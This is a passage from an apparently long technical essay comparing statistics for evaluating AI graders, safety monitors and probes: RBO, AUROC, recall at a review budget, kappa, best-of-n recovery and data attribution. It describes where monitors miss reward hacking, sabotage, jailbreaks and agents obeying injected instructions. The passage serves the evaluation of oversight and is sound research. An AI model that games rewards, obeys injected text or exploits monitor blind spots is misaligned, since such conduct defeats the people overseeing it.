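Even the maximum score for rank-biased overlap depends on how a paper treats the overlap beyond the last ranked item. *GUDA* (2026), a study of attribution for image generators, leaves that overlap out, so a perfect ranking of 16 visual styles scores only 0.815 at p = 0.9.

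For complete rankings without ties, the missing reference point follows from the chance level for top-k overlap, which is d/n at depth d in rankings of n items. *From Benchmarks to the Bench* (2026) uses an equivalent baseline for AI systems that match drugs with proteins. Averaging d/n with RBO's weights, and counting the overlap beyond depth n as 1, gives:

expected RBO = (1 − pⁿ) / (n(1 − p))

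For 100,000 documents at p = 0.99, the expected score under random order is 0.001, so almost any visible overlap exceeds chance. For ten transcripts, it is 0.651 at p = 0.9 and 0.915 at p = 0.98, the random-order averages in the earlier comparison. Subtracting the expected score from the actual score, then dividing by 1 minus the expected score, gives a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

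| | Proxy A | Proxy B | Proxy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.886 | 0.797 | 0.855 |
| Rescaled | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| RBO, p = 0.98 | 0.965 | 0.955 | 0.970 |
| Rescaled | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

The three scores at p = 0.98 looked almost identical before rescaling. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the proxies, so it helps with judging whether a proxy is good enough but not with choosing between them.

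Weighted versions of rho and tau often do not average 0 for random rankings, and *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (Lombardo, 2025) offers a comparable correction for them. Lists that share only some items are harder to correct for, because the baseline depends on how many items each list could have contained. *Average Rank-Biased Overlap between independent rankings* (Dragnev, 2024) estimates average scores for unrelated rankings empirically.

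### How harmful each item is

RBO uses only ranks. If the oracle's two worst transcripts are a sabotaged safety test and a rude reply, swapping them lowers RBO by the same amount as if both were sabotaged tests.

Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2010), in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, offer one answer. They start from Kendall's count of pairs in the wrong order and give each item a weight, so that a misordered pair costs the product of its two weights:

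weighted distance = Σ wᵢwⱼ, over all pairs in the wrong order

Suppose the most harmful of the ten transcripts has a weight of 10, the next two have a weight of 2, and the rest have a weight of 1. The penalty for misordering a pair is the product of its two weights. Proxy B places transcript 1 below five others, for a penalty of 20 + 20 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 70. Proxy C reverses the order of the top three, for a penalty of 20 + 20 + 4 = 44. Proxy A misorders 21 pairs, but only among the mildest transcripts, so its penalty is 21. Without weights, the penalties are 21 for A, 5 for B and 3 for C, so the weights move A from last place to first.

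Multiplying the weights heavily penalizes swapping two equally terrible transcripts, though it hardly matters which one a reviewer reads first. Kumar and Vassilvitskii's full formula can fix this because it also multiplies each pair's penalty by the distance between the two items. If that distance is the difference in harm, swapping equally harmful transcripts adds no penalty.

The formula can also include position weights based on observed behaviour. For search results, Kumar and Vassilvitskii used click rates, which fell from 49% for the first result to 15% for the second and 3% for the tenth. A safety team could use records of how far down a list its reviewers usually read.

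They tested the weights on tens of thousands of Yahoo search queries, using two distances to find the queries with the worst results. One distance was based on Kendall's pairs and the other on how far each item moved. The two distances agreed on more of these queries with weights than without. This shows that the weighted distances are more consistent with each other, but not that they found the right queries.

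Item weights also have drawbacks. The formula requires both rankings to contain the same items, so unlike RBO, it can't compare partial lists. It also requires numerical harm scores from the oracle, and the result depends on their scale. If an expert rates three transcripts 9, 6 and 3, someone has to decide whether the first is three times as bad as the last or a hundred times.

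## The case for measuring the decision itself

Position weights and harm weights are both guesses about how much a ranking error will matter. When people use a proxy for one particular decision, they can often measure the effect of errors directly. For example, a grader may choose which of several answers a user sees, a monitor may stop a session, or a pass mark may decide whether a model is released. Supporters of this view would report how good those decisions are and use rank statistics only to diagnose bad ones.

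### Choosing one answer from several

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studies best-of-n selection, in which a system produces several answers to a prompt and the user gets the one a grader scores highest. The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each. All four answers came from Llama models. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote three of them, two with the same instructions and one with different instructions, and a larger model wrote the fourth. GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 100.

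The oracle was a score from 0 to 1 that came with each answer in the released dataset. Landesberg took these scores as given and acknowledges that they are only proxies for true quality.

The main measure is recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the grader obtains:

recovery = (quality of the grader's choices − quality of random choices) / (quality of the best choices − quality of random choices)

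Each quality is an average of oracle scores. Suppose random choice averages 0.70 and perfect choice averages 0.80. A grader whose choices average 0.75 has a recovery of 50%, and one whose choices average 0.68 has a recovery of −20%. Landesberg also reports top-1 accuracy, the share of prompts on which the grader picks the answer the oracle rates highest.

| Measure | GPT-5 as grader |
|---|---|
| Correlation over all answers | 0.47 |
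| Correlation within prompts | 0.27 |
| Recovery | 21.0% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% |
| Pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal scores | 67% |

Choosing among four answers at random would give a top-1 accuracy of 25%, so the grader was only slightly better than chance at finding the best one. A team that had seen only the correlation of 0.47 would probably have expected a higher accuracy.

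### How a pooled correlation rewards knowledge of the prompts

The overall correlation pools answers to different prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, so a grader can get a high correlation by recognising which prompts are easy. This doesn't help it choose between answers to the same prompt.

In this invented example, two graders score two answers to an easy prompt and two to a hard one.

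| | Easy, answer 1 | Easy, answer 2 | Hard, answer 1 | Hard, answer 2 | Pooled correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | | |
| Grader X | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0% |
| Grader Y | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.95 | −100% |

Graders X and Y both have a nearly perfect correlation with the oracle. But X's scores don't distinguish between the answers to a prompt, and Y scores the worse answer higher every time.

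To measure this effect in real data, Landesberg split each score into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. The within-prompt correlation is the correlation between the grader's deviations and the oracle's. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the grader's scores and 81% of the variance in the oracle's. The pooled correlation is then a sum of two parts:

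r = r_between × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r_within × √(0.26 × 0.19)

With a pooled correlation of 0.47 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, the correlation between prompt averages must be about 0.53. The between-prompt part of the sum is then 0.41, and the within-prompt part is only 0.06. If the variance shares stayed the same, a grader with no ability to choose between answers would still have a pooled correlation of 0.41, and one with a perfect within-prompt correlation would reach only 0.63. The pooled correlation therefore varies little across the whole range of skill that matters for this decision.

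Rescaling a grader's scores can widen the gap between pooled correlation and recovery. Landesberg adjusted five graders' scores to match the oracle's level without reversing the order of any answers. The pooled correlation rose by about 23% on average, while recovery hardly changed.

Ties made the selection worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and at least two answers almost always shared the top score, so the final choice among them was random. When GPT-5 gave two answers different scores, it agreed with the oracle about which was better 68% of the time.

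### Other graders and other candidates

Landesberg repeated the test with five graders on a sample of 500 prompts.

| Grader | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

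Pooled correlation and recovery rank the five graders in the same order, so a team would have picked GPT-5.2 on either measure. Within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. The table therefore supports using recovery to test whether a grader is good enough, but gives no evidence that it would change which grader a team chooses.

The same correlation can accompany very different levels of recovery in different set-ups. With GPT-5.2's scores as the oracle, the small model GPT-4.1-nano had a pooled correlation of 0.49 but a recovery of only 2%. In a pilot with only 24 prompts, where one model wrote all four answers, as is common in practice, GPT-4.1-mini had a correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 2.2%. Landesberg also tested 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, using the correctness of each answer as the oracle. Most of the oracle's variance was within problems,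 and the pooled and within-problem correlations were closer, at 0.38 and 0.30, but recovery was still only 30%.

Recovery also depends on which candidates are compared. The dataset included a deliberately bad fifth answer to each prompt, which the main test left out. When Landesberg included comparisons with it, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, though the grader was no better at separating similar answers. A team that reports recovery needs to test it on the kind of candidates the team will choose between.

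Landesberg suggests that selecting among four answers becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. This is a rough guide at best, because the same analysis estimates that a correlation of 0.17 is enough for 25% recovery, yet GPT-5 recovered only 21.0% with a correlation of 0.27.

### Comparing answers directly

A grader that gives two answers the same score may still be able to say which is better. Landesberg tested this by showing GPT-5 7,000 pairs of answers and asking it to choose A, B or a tie. Compared with scoring each answer separately, this reduced the share of ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. When separate scoring had tied two answers that the oracle scored differently, GPT-5 nearly always chose one, and 78.5% of those choices were correct. Some pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which raised recovery for both methods, but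 both judged the same pairs.

The results with four candidates were mixed.

| Grader and test | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, two answers, 7,000 pairs | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5, four answers, 3,741 prompts, most comparisons missing | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5, four answers, 40 prompts, all six comparisons | 79.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, four answers, 100 prompts, all six comparisons | 26.2% | 12.3% |

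When the graders compared every answer with every other, they did worse than when they scored each answer separately, and they used more than twice as many tokens. These two tests were small, and GPT-5's recovery with separate scores was almost four times its recovery on the main benchmark, so the levels can't be compared between rows. A team that switches to direct comparisons because they worked for pairs should test them again with the number of candidates it will use.

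Landesberg also measured the decision of when to consult the oracle. One rule sends it the prompts on which the grader's top two scores are closest. Checking a quarter of 500 prompts this way gave an average quality of 0.800, compared with 0.798 for checking prompts at random and 0.836 for the best possible selection. The top two scores were nearly always tied, so the gap between them carried almost no information. Asking the grader for a confidence interval and checking the prompts with the widest intervals raised quality to 0.808, about a quarter of the possible gain.

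The study covers choosing among finished answers, but not training a model on a grader's scores. Landesberg accepts pooled correlation for ranking models across many prompts. Farzi and Dietz found that even inaccurate labels could be enough for that task.

### Two measures for monitors, and AUROC

A monitor's scores lead to decisions once someone sets a threshold or a review budget. For a threshold, researchers can measure recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. They set the threshold so that the monitor flags a chosen share of harmless items, such as 1%, and report the share of harmful items it catches. METR, for example, reported that a monitor caught 87% of reward hacking at a 5% false-alarm rate. For a review budget that lets reviewers read B items, researchers can measure the share of all harmful items that appear among the first B in the monitor's ranking. This is called recall within a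 review budget.

Many papers instead lead with the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from its strictest setting to its loosest. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives an equivalent definition:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

S⁺ is the score of a random harmful item and S⁻ is the score of a random harmless one. AUROC is the chance that the monitor ranks the harmful item higher, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. Like Kendall's tau, it counts correctly ordered pairs with equal weight, but it uses only pairs with one harmful and one harmless item.

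Suppose 20 of 10,000 transcripts are harmful and reviewers have time to read 200. Monitor 1 places all 20 at ranks 301 to 320. Monitor 2 places 15 of them at ranks 1 to 15 and the other five at ranks 5,101 to 5,105.

Monitor 1 ranks every harmful transcript below 300 harmless ones and above the other 9,680, so its AUROC is 9,680/9,980, or 0.97. Monitor 2 ranks 15 harmful transcripts above every harmless one and the other five above 49% of the harmless ones, so its AUROC is (15 × 1 + 5 × 0.49)/20, or 0.87.

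| | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Harmful transcripts found in 200 reviews | 0 | 15 |
| Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate | 0% | 75% |
| Recall at a 5% false-alarm rate | 100% | 75% |
| Reviews needed to find all 20 | 320 | 5,105 |

Reviewers who chose monitor 1 for its AUROC would find no harmful transcripts, because they would stop before rank 301. The five harmful transcripts in the middle of monitor 2's list lower its AUROC a lot, because each ranks below thousands of harmless ones, but reviewers would not read that far down either list.

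Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate can mislead in the same way if the rate doesn't match the review budget. At 5%, monitor 1 has higher recall but produces 499 false alarms, more than twice what the reviewers can read. When harmful cases are rare, a budget of 200 reviews in 10,000 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 2%. With a budget of 400 reviews, monitor 1 would be the right choice.

### Studies that report both kinds of figure

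Activation probes, a common kind of monitor, are small classifiers that read the internal activity a model already produces, so running one adds very little computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, meaning those that could lead to serious harm. Their chosen probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on the development data. On the test data, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The two metrics also ranked monitors differently, as the probes had a higher AUROC than a prompted Llama-3.1-8B but lower recall at 1% false alarms.

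McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probes and most of the language-model monitors could not work alone where false alarms directly affect users. They still recommend probes as a first filter because the probes' recall was much better at false-alarm rates of 20% to 40%. Those rates are acceptable if a second monitor checks whatever the probe flags.

Gao tested monitors that use a model's activations, in some cases together with its visible text, and set thresholds for two false-alarm budgets.

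| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Recall, 5% budget | Recall, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Whether the model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| Whether an agent will obey injected instructions | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |

Part of this shortfall comes from caution. Gao required 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate was within budget, and with only 69 harmless calibration cases for the high-stakes task, the 5% threshold produced false alarms on less than 1% of the test cases. A looser threshold would have caught more. In the last row, AUROC and recall also measure different things, since AUROC treats each attempt by the agent separately, while recall covers 38 cases with up to ten attempts each. Even so, someone reading only the AUROC column would not have guessed that the third monitor missed all 38 cases at the stricter setting.

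This difference in units also affects real monitoring. If a monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of attempts and an agent makes ten independent attempts at a task, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A team that pays for each task reviewed needs to know the false-alarm rate per task.

AUROC can even fall when a monitor gets better at its intended task. Gao trained a version of the refusal monitor to do well only at false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit its recall rose from 78% to 81% and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The experiment was exploratory, and a similar attempt for a 5% limit lowered recall from 72% to 57%.

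Accuracy can hide the same problem. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared safety classifiers with and without reasoning before they answered. Reasoning generally improved accuracy, but at a 1% false-alarm rate, it cut one fine-tuned classifier's recall from 40.0% to 13.8%. Reasoning pushed the scores towards the extremes. In one example, the model's estimated probability that a safe message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. When harmless messages are scored as almost certainly unsafe, a threshold strict enough to exclude them also excludes most of the harmful ones.

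The choice of measure matters less in some comparisons. *Telling FIBS* (2026) found that probes for detecting sabotage usually beat a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 on both AUROC and recall at a 1% false alarm rate. The gap was fairly small in AUROC but as large as 28 percentage points in recall. A team deciding whether to build probes would have seen a much stronger case for them in the recall figures.

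### Putting a price on each kind of error

Fixing the false-alarm rate does not settle how many additional cases a method must catch to justify one more false alarm. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set this trade-off for probes that detect requests to Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. They chose each method's threshold on validation data by minimising a weighted sum of false-alarm and miss rates, with the most weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic. They then compared the methods by the same weighted error on test data chosen to differ from the validation data.

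On this measure, the best method combined a probe with a language model. The probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of requests to the language model. The combination had a lower error than either alone, though the uncertainty was wide. The work informed the probes that Google DeepMind deployed. Choosing the weights takes judgement, as choosing p and k does, but a product team can more easily discuss how many customers it would accept blocking to stop one attack than how persistent an imaginary reader is.

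### Pass marks and constant offsets

For pass-or-fail decisions, the level of a grader's scores matters as well as their order. Adding the same number to every score changes neither its distance from the average nor its rank, so Pearson's correlation, rho and tau don't change. The grader in the Bloom example always scores two points too low. If an expert gives eight transcripts the scores 3 through 10, the expert flags four at Bloom's threshold of 7, but the grader flags only two.

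Cohen's kappa, which Farzi and Dietz used for relevance labels, compares the decisions themselves:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed share of matching decisions, and P_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each side flags a transcript. In the example, the expert and the grader agree on six of eight transcripts, so P_o is 0.75. The expert flags half of the transcripts and the grader flags a quarter, so P_e = 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.5.

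Kappa depends strongly on the base rate. The table uses the monitor from the earlier example with 10,000 sessions. The monitor catches 87% of bad sessions and flags 5% of good ones.

| | Half the sessions are bad | 2% of the sessions are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 91% | 95% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 92% |
| Kappa | 0.82 | 0.38 |

The monitor's error rates are the same in both columns, yet kappa falls by more than half while simple agreement rises. The fall reflects a real problem, since most of the monitor's flags are wrong when bad sessions are rare. But kappa on a balanced test set will usually be higher than in deployment, and kappas from samples with different base rates are not comparable. Kappa also weights missed bad sessions and false alarms equally, so a safety team needs the two error rates as well.

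### Validations that check the level

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 language models as graders of factual answers in two steps. Three people had scored each of 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right. The first step required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 models passed. The second required a model's average kappa with the individual annotators to be close to or above the annotators' average kappa with each other, which was 0.801. Only 27 models passed both steps, so a quarter of those with a high correlation did not match the human scores closely enough. The paper shows how this can happen with a hypothetical grader that scores 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1 and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45.

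Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, validated a grader for German law exams against three blind human reviews of each of 45 solutions. They report four figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with the average reviewer | 0.76 |
| Kappa for pass or fail | 0.60 |
| Average size of an error, out of 100 points | 10.8 |
| Average offset, out of 100 points | −0.01 |

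The offset was almost zero because the grader was too harsh on some solutions and too lenient on others. With a pass mark of 50 and a typical error of about 11 points, it could easily fail a solution that deserved 55. The highest and lowest of the three human reviews differed by 23.9 points on average, so part of the grader's error reflects uncertainty in the oracle. Agreement was lower on the 15 solutions written by AI, with a correlation of 0.64, although a sample that small can only suggest a difference. Safety graders mostly score text written by models, so validating them on human writing may overstate their accuracy.

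Offsets are common. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models and cheaper classifiers with human ratings from seven benchmarks. On six of the seven sets of graded scales, all the language models gave lower average ratings than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that unstated rating conventions could explain this, since the models never saw how the human raters had used the scale.

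Supporters of correlation can reply that a team can correct a constant offset by moving the threshold. If a grader always scores two points low, the team can lower the threshold by two points, and the correlation then describes the remaining errors. This works only if the offset is constant around the threshold, and the team needs oracle labels there to check this. It can use those same labels to measure the pass-or-fail decisions directly.

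### When the use changes

A decision measure describes only one use of a proxy. Monitor 2 is better for 200 reviews, but monitor 1 is better for 400. Direct comparisons that helped GPT-5 choose between two answers did not reliably help it choose among four. Researchers who publish a tool for unknown users can't measure every decision in advance, and some have no decision in mind. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reasonably uses AUROC, which needs no threshold, as its main measure because the paper studies how clearly a model's internal states separate truth from lies. It leaves false-alarm limits to future work on deployment.

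Thresholds set on one population also fail to transfer to another. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. With thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated dataset, one detector flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model it was monitoring. In Gao's test of agents, thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate within 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%.

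Rank statistics such as AUROC also depend on the test population, which can't be seen from the value alone. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) compared probes for detecting malicious instructions hidden in the text an agent reads. On the standard test, they all had an AUROC near 1.00. On harmless text closely matched to the attacks, the standard probe flagged 80% of cases and a probe trained with such examples flagged 17%. When AUROC was calculated on the matched text, it was 0.87 for the standard probe and 0.98 for the other. The standard test missed the problem because its harmless examples were too easy to distinguish from attacks.

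Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the actual false-alarm rate on deployment-like traffic and the recall for each type of attack, with AUROC as a complementary figure. A model update can make the old threshold wrong even when the ranking still holds, so *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) measures the two separately. It reports AUROC for the ranking and, for the threshold, the false-alarm rate divided by its target, where 1 means the monitor is still on target.

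If researchers publish the proxy's score and the oracle's label for each item, anyone can calculate recall for a different budget, or weighted error with different weights, without new labels. But a new population requires new labels, whether the statistic is a decision measure or a correlation. Gao gives a minimum of 59 independent harmless cases for setting a threshold with 95% confidence at a 5% false-alarm rate. The same formula gives 299 for a 1% rate. For best-of-n selection, Landesberg estimated recovery at between 17% and 29% from oracle labels on a random tenth of the 5,000 prompts. That range is narrow enough to reject a weak grader but too wide to choose between two similar ones.

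## Does the choice of statistic change which proxy wins?

In the ten-transcript example, every proxy wins on some statistic, but the example is invented. Real proxies may differ so clearly that any sensible statistic ranks them in the same order, as pooled correlation and recovery did with Landesberg's five graders. If this were usually true, it would hardly matter which of the four views a researcher held.

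Several studies have scored the same proxies in more than one way, and some found a different winner. These studies are easy to misread because researchers who change the statistic often also change the oracle or the set of items, and either of those changes can alter the result.

### Finding circuits with rough estimates

A circuit is a small part of a model's network that performs a particular task. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, searched for circuits by scoring edges, the connections that carry activity between components. They estimated each edge's effect with attribution patching and kept the highest-scoring edges. They compared this with ACDC, an automated search that removes edges one at a time and checks each removal with activation patching, which requires a separate model run for each check.

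Earlier researchers had worked out circuits by hand for three tasks, so the oracle was a yes-or-no label for whether an edge belonged to the known circuit. Attribution patching had the highest AUROC on two of the tasks, and ACDC did better on the third. But attribution patching's estimates of the edges' effects were poor. On one task, completing the documentation of a Python function, they had an R² of 0.27 with the effects that activation patching measured. R² is the square of Pearson's correlation, so the correlation was about 0.52.

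A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose three of ten edges belong to a circuit, with true effects of 10, 2 and 2, and the other seven have no effect. A proxy estimates the three circuit effects as 2, 2 and 10, and the rest as 0. R² is only 0.08, because the proxy gives its largest estimate to an edge whose true effect is 2. But all three circuit edges score above the other seven, so AUROC and top-3 overlap are both 1.

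Syed and colleagues found signs of this pattern. On a task about who receives an object, only six edges outside the circuit scored above 0.25 or below -0.25. On the documentation task, the gradient overestimated the effects of the edges furthest from the general trend. Overestimating an edge that belongs near the top lowers R² but leaves the edge near the top.

The oracle also differed between the two figures. R² compares the estimates with measured effects, while AUROC compares them with circuits that people found, which Syed and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect. If a method flagged an important edge that people had overlooked, it would count as a false alarm. The study also gives no R² for ACDC, so it shows that a method with weak correlation can win, but not that correlation would have picked ACDC.

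The later tests by Kramár and colleagues and by Zhang and Wang all used direct intervention as the oracle, which removes the doubt about hand-made circuits. Attribution patching still did well at the top of the ranking, even on GPT-2, where its Kendall's tau was only 0.57. A proxy can therefore do well at the top of the ranking despite a middling correlation over the whole ranking, even when both are measured against the same oracle.

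### Tracing facts to training data

Fact tracing means finding the training examples from which a model learned a fact. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) compared the word-matching search BM25 with two methods that use the model itself. One, TracIn, measures how similar the gradients of the query and the training example are at several points in training. The other compares the model's internal representations of the two texts. The ground truth was a set of labels showing which Wikipedia sentences state each fact.

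The best score on reciprocal rank among the model-based methods came from adding TracIn and the representation method together.

| | Mean reciprocal rank | Recall in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.78 | 60.9% |
| TracIn plus representations | 0.68 | 61.6% |

Here the proxies, the oracle and the items are the same, and only the statistic changes. BM25 clearly leads on reciprocal rank, but the difference on recall is too small to favour either method. One likely reason is that BM25 ranks a sentence worded like the query near the top, which is enough for a high reciprocal rank, but has more trouble finding sentences that state the fact in other words.

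Changing the data had a larger effect. Akyürek and colleagues invented facts about numbered entities and wrote each entity's name in several ways, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so that matching words would help less. TracIn then beat BM25 on reciprocal rank (1.00 to 0.88), the share of its top ten results that were correct (99.5% to 52%) and recall (8.0% to 4.2%). *FASTTRACK* (2024) similarly reports that BM25's precision and recall both fell sharply after the researchers paraphrased the queries.

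The number of wrong candidates also matters. To save computation, Akyürek and colleagues had the model-based methods rank only the correct sentences and a few hundred others, which gives an upper limit on those methods' scores. That limit can be far above the score from a full search. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) report that their version of TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 with 300 wrong candidates per query and 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences.

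Chang and colleagues also introduced a measure they call the tail-patch score. They took a trained model with 8 billion parameters, trained it for one more step on a retrieved sentence, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They averaged this score over the top ten sentences for each query. The table compares BM25, Gecko (a text-embedding search), and TrackStar (their own gradient method).

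| Sentences chosen by | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a correct sentence in the top ten | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 77% | +0.41% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 79% | +0.31% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 50% | +0.90% |
| The oracle's own labels | perfect by definition | perfect by definition | +0.52% |

Text search wins on the first two measures and the gradient method wins on the third. The winner changes because the third measure, the tail-patch score, uses the effect on the model as its oracle instead of whether a sentence states the fact. The labelled sentences in the last row would score perfectly on any statistic that rewards finding sentences that state the fact, whatever its weights, but they raise the answer's probability less than TrackStar's choices do. So no reweighting of the first oracle's ranking would reproduce the tail-patch score.

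The gap was wider when they searched all 365 million passages of the model's training data. BM25 had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.687 and a tail-patch score of +0.83%, while TrackStar had 0.338 and +2.11%. Many passages that raised the probability of an answer did not state the fact. For a query about where Alemayehu Shumye died, TrackStar's top result was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The shared first name may have been enough for the model to guess Addis Ababa, the right city.

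The tail-patch score is biased toward gradient methods because it resembles their calculation. They estimate how a small training step on one text would affect another, and the tail-patch test takes such a step. The score is also only a stand-in for retraining without the document. Even so, the two oracles serve different purposes, since checking whether the training data supports a claim calls for the passages that state it, and removing a harmful habit calls for the ones that changed the model.

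### Two statistics that agree

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) plotted LDS against the tail-patch score for many methods and settings on GPT2-small, and the points lay close to a straight line. For LDS, they drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained five models on each. For the tail-patch score, they took one training step on each method's top examples together. The two scores could easily have ranked methods differently, because LDS uses the attribution score of every training example and a tail-patch test uses only the few at the top.

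This agreement is useful in practice because the tail-patch score needs no retraining. Li and colleagues relied on it for models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, for which computing LDS was infeasible.

RepSim, which finds training examples whose internal representations resemble the query's, was furthest from the line. Li and colleagues suspect this is because it does not use gradients. They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade how relevant each method's top result was to the query on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3-7B. LoRIF is their own method, and LoGRA is an earlier method that stores gradients less compactly.

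| Method | Tail-patch score | Relevance, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| LoRIF | 0.986% | 3.04 |
| LoGRA | 0.546% | 2.49 |
| RepSim | 0.144% | 2.83 |

LoRIF wins on both, while RepSim and LoGRA change places. As in fact tracing, relevance and influence are different oracles.

Apart from the exception, the methods all use gradients, and many of the points are the same method with more or less compression. Compression probably makes the whole ranking less accurate, including the top, so the loss shows up in any statistic. A method that doesn't use gradients can be accurate in one part of the ranking and inaccurate in another. The straight line is therefore good evidence for using the tail-patch score to tune a gradient method, but weaker evidence for using it to compare gradient methods with other kinds.

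In the same study, both gradient methods traced many sensitive queries to one training example in which the assistant adds a disclaimer and then writes the discriminatory monologue it was asked for. RepSim did not retrieve this example because the queries were about other subjects. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to add a disclaimer and then comply, though they did not retrain without the example to check.

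The researchers did retrain in other tests, and LoRIF mostly stayed ahead of LoGRA. LoRIF had an LDS of 0.343 and LoGRA 0.312. When single examples were removed from a small training set, the average rank correlation between scores and measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA. Removing the top quarter of the full training set raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 13.1 with LoRIF's ranking and 12.7 with LoGRA's. Removing only the top 128 examples raised it by 0.87 and 0.90, which are too close to separate with ten queries, so this result gives no reason to prefer either method to someone who cares only about the highest-ranked examples.

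Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, found similarly mixed results. When they calculated attribution scores on untrained networks, both LDS and a test of finding deliberately mislabelled examples favoured TRAK and put representer point selection close to chance. With GPT-2, however, TRAK's LDS was 0.182 using the model from before fine-tuning and 0.161 using the fine-tuned one. When they trained on the 60% of the data with the highest scores, the two sets of scores gave comparable results, so the difference in LDS mattered little for choosing training data.

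They also warn that LDS tests predictions about models retrained on many subsets, so it can't establish whether a method explains one particular trained model. Someone investigating a deployed model's behaviour usually wants to explain that one model.

### When only good candidates remain

Machine translation has a longer record of such comparisons than AI safety does. Researchers score translations with automatic metrics, which are proxies for human ratings, and the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) tests the metrics. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) examined a result from 2019. The metrics' correlation with human ratings was generally above 0.8, but in seven of 18 language pairs it fell as the organisers narrowed the comparison to the best systems. It approached zero or became negative when only four systems were left.

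Part of this fall is arithmetic. If a proxy's errors are unrelated to true quality, its Pearson correlation with the oracle is:

r = s / √(s² + e²)

Here s is the spread (standard deviation) of true quality among the items, and e is the spread of the proxy's errors. If one proxy has an e of 1 and another has an e of 2, their correlations with true quality are 0.95 and 0.83 on varied items with an s of 3. On similar items with an s of 0.5, the correlations drop to 0.45 and 0.24, although neither proxy has become less accurate. The proxy with the smaller errors wins on both sets of items. Narrowing the range changes the winner only by chance or if the proxies' errors differ from one part of the range to another.

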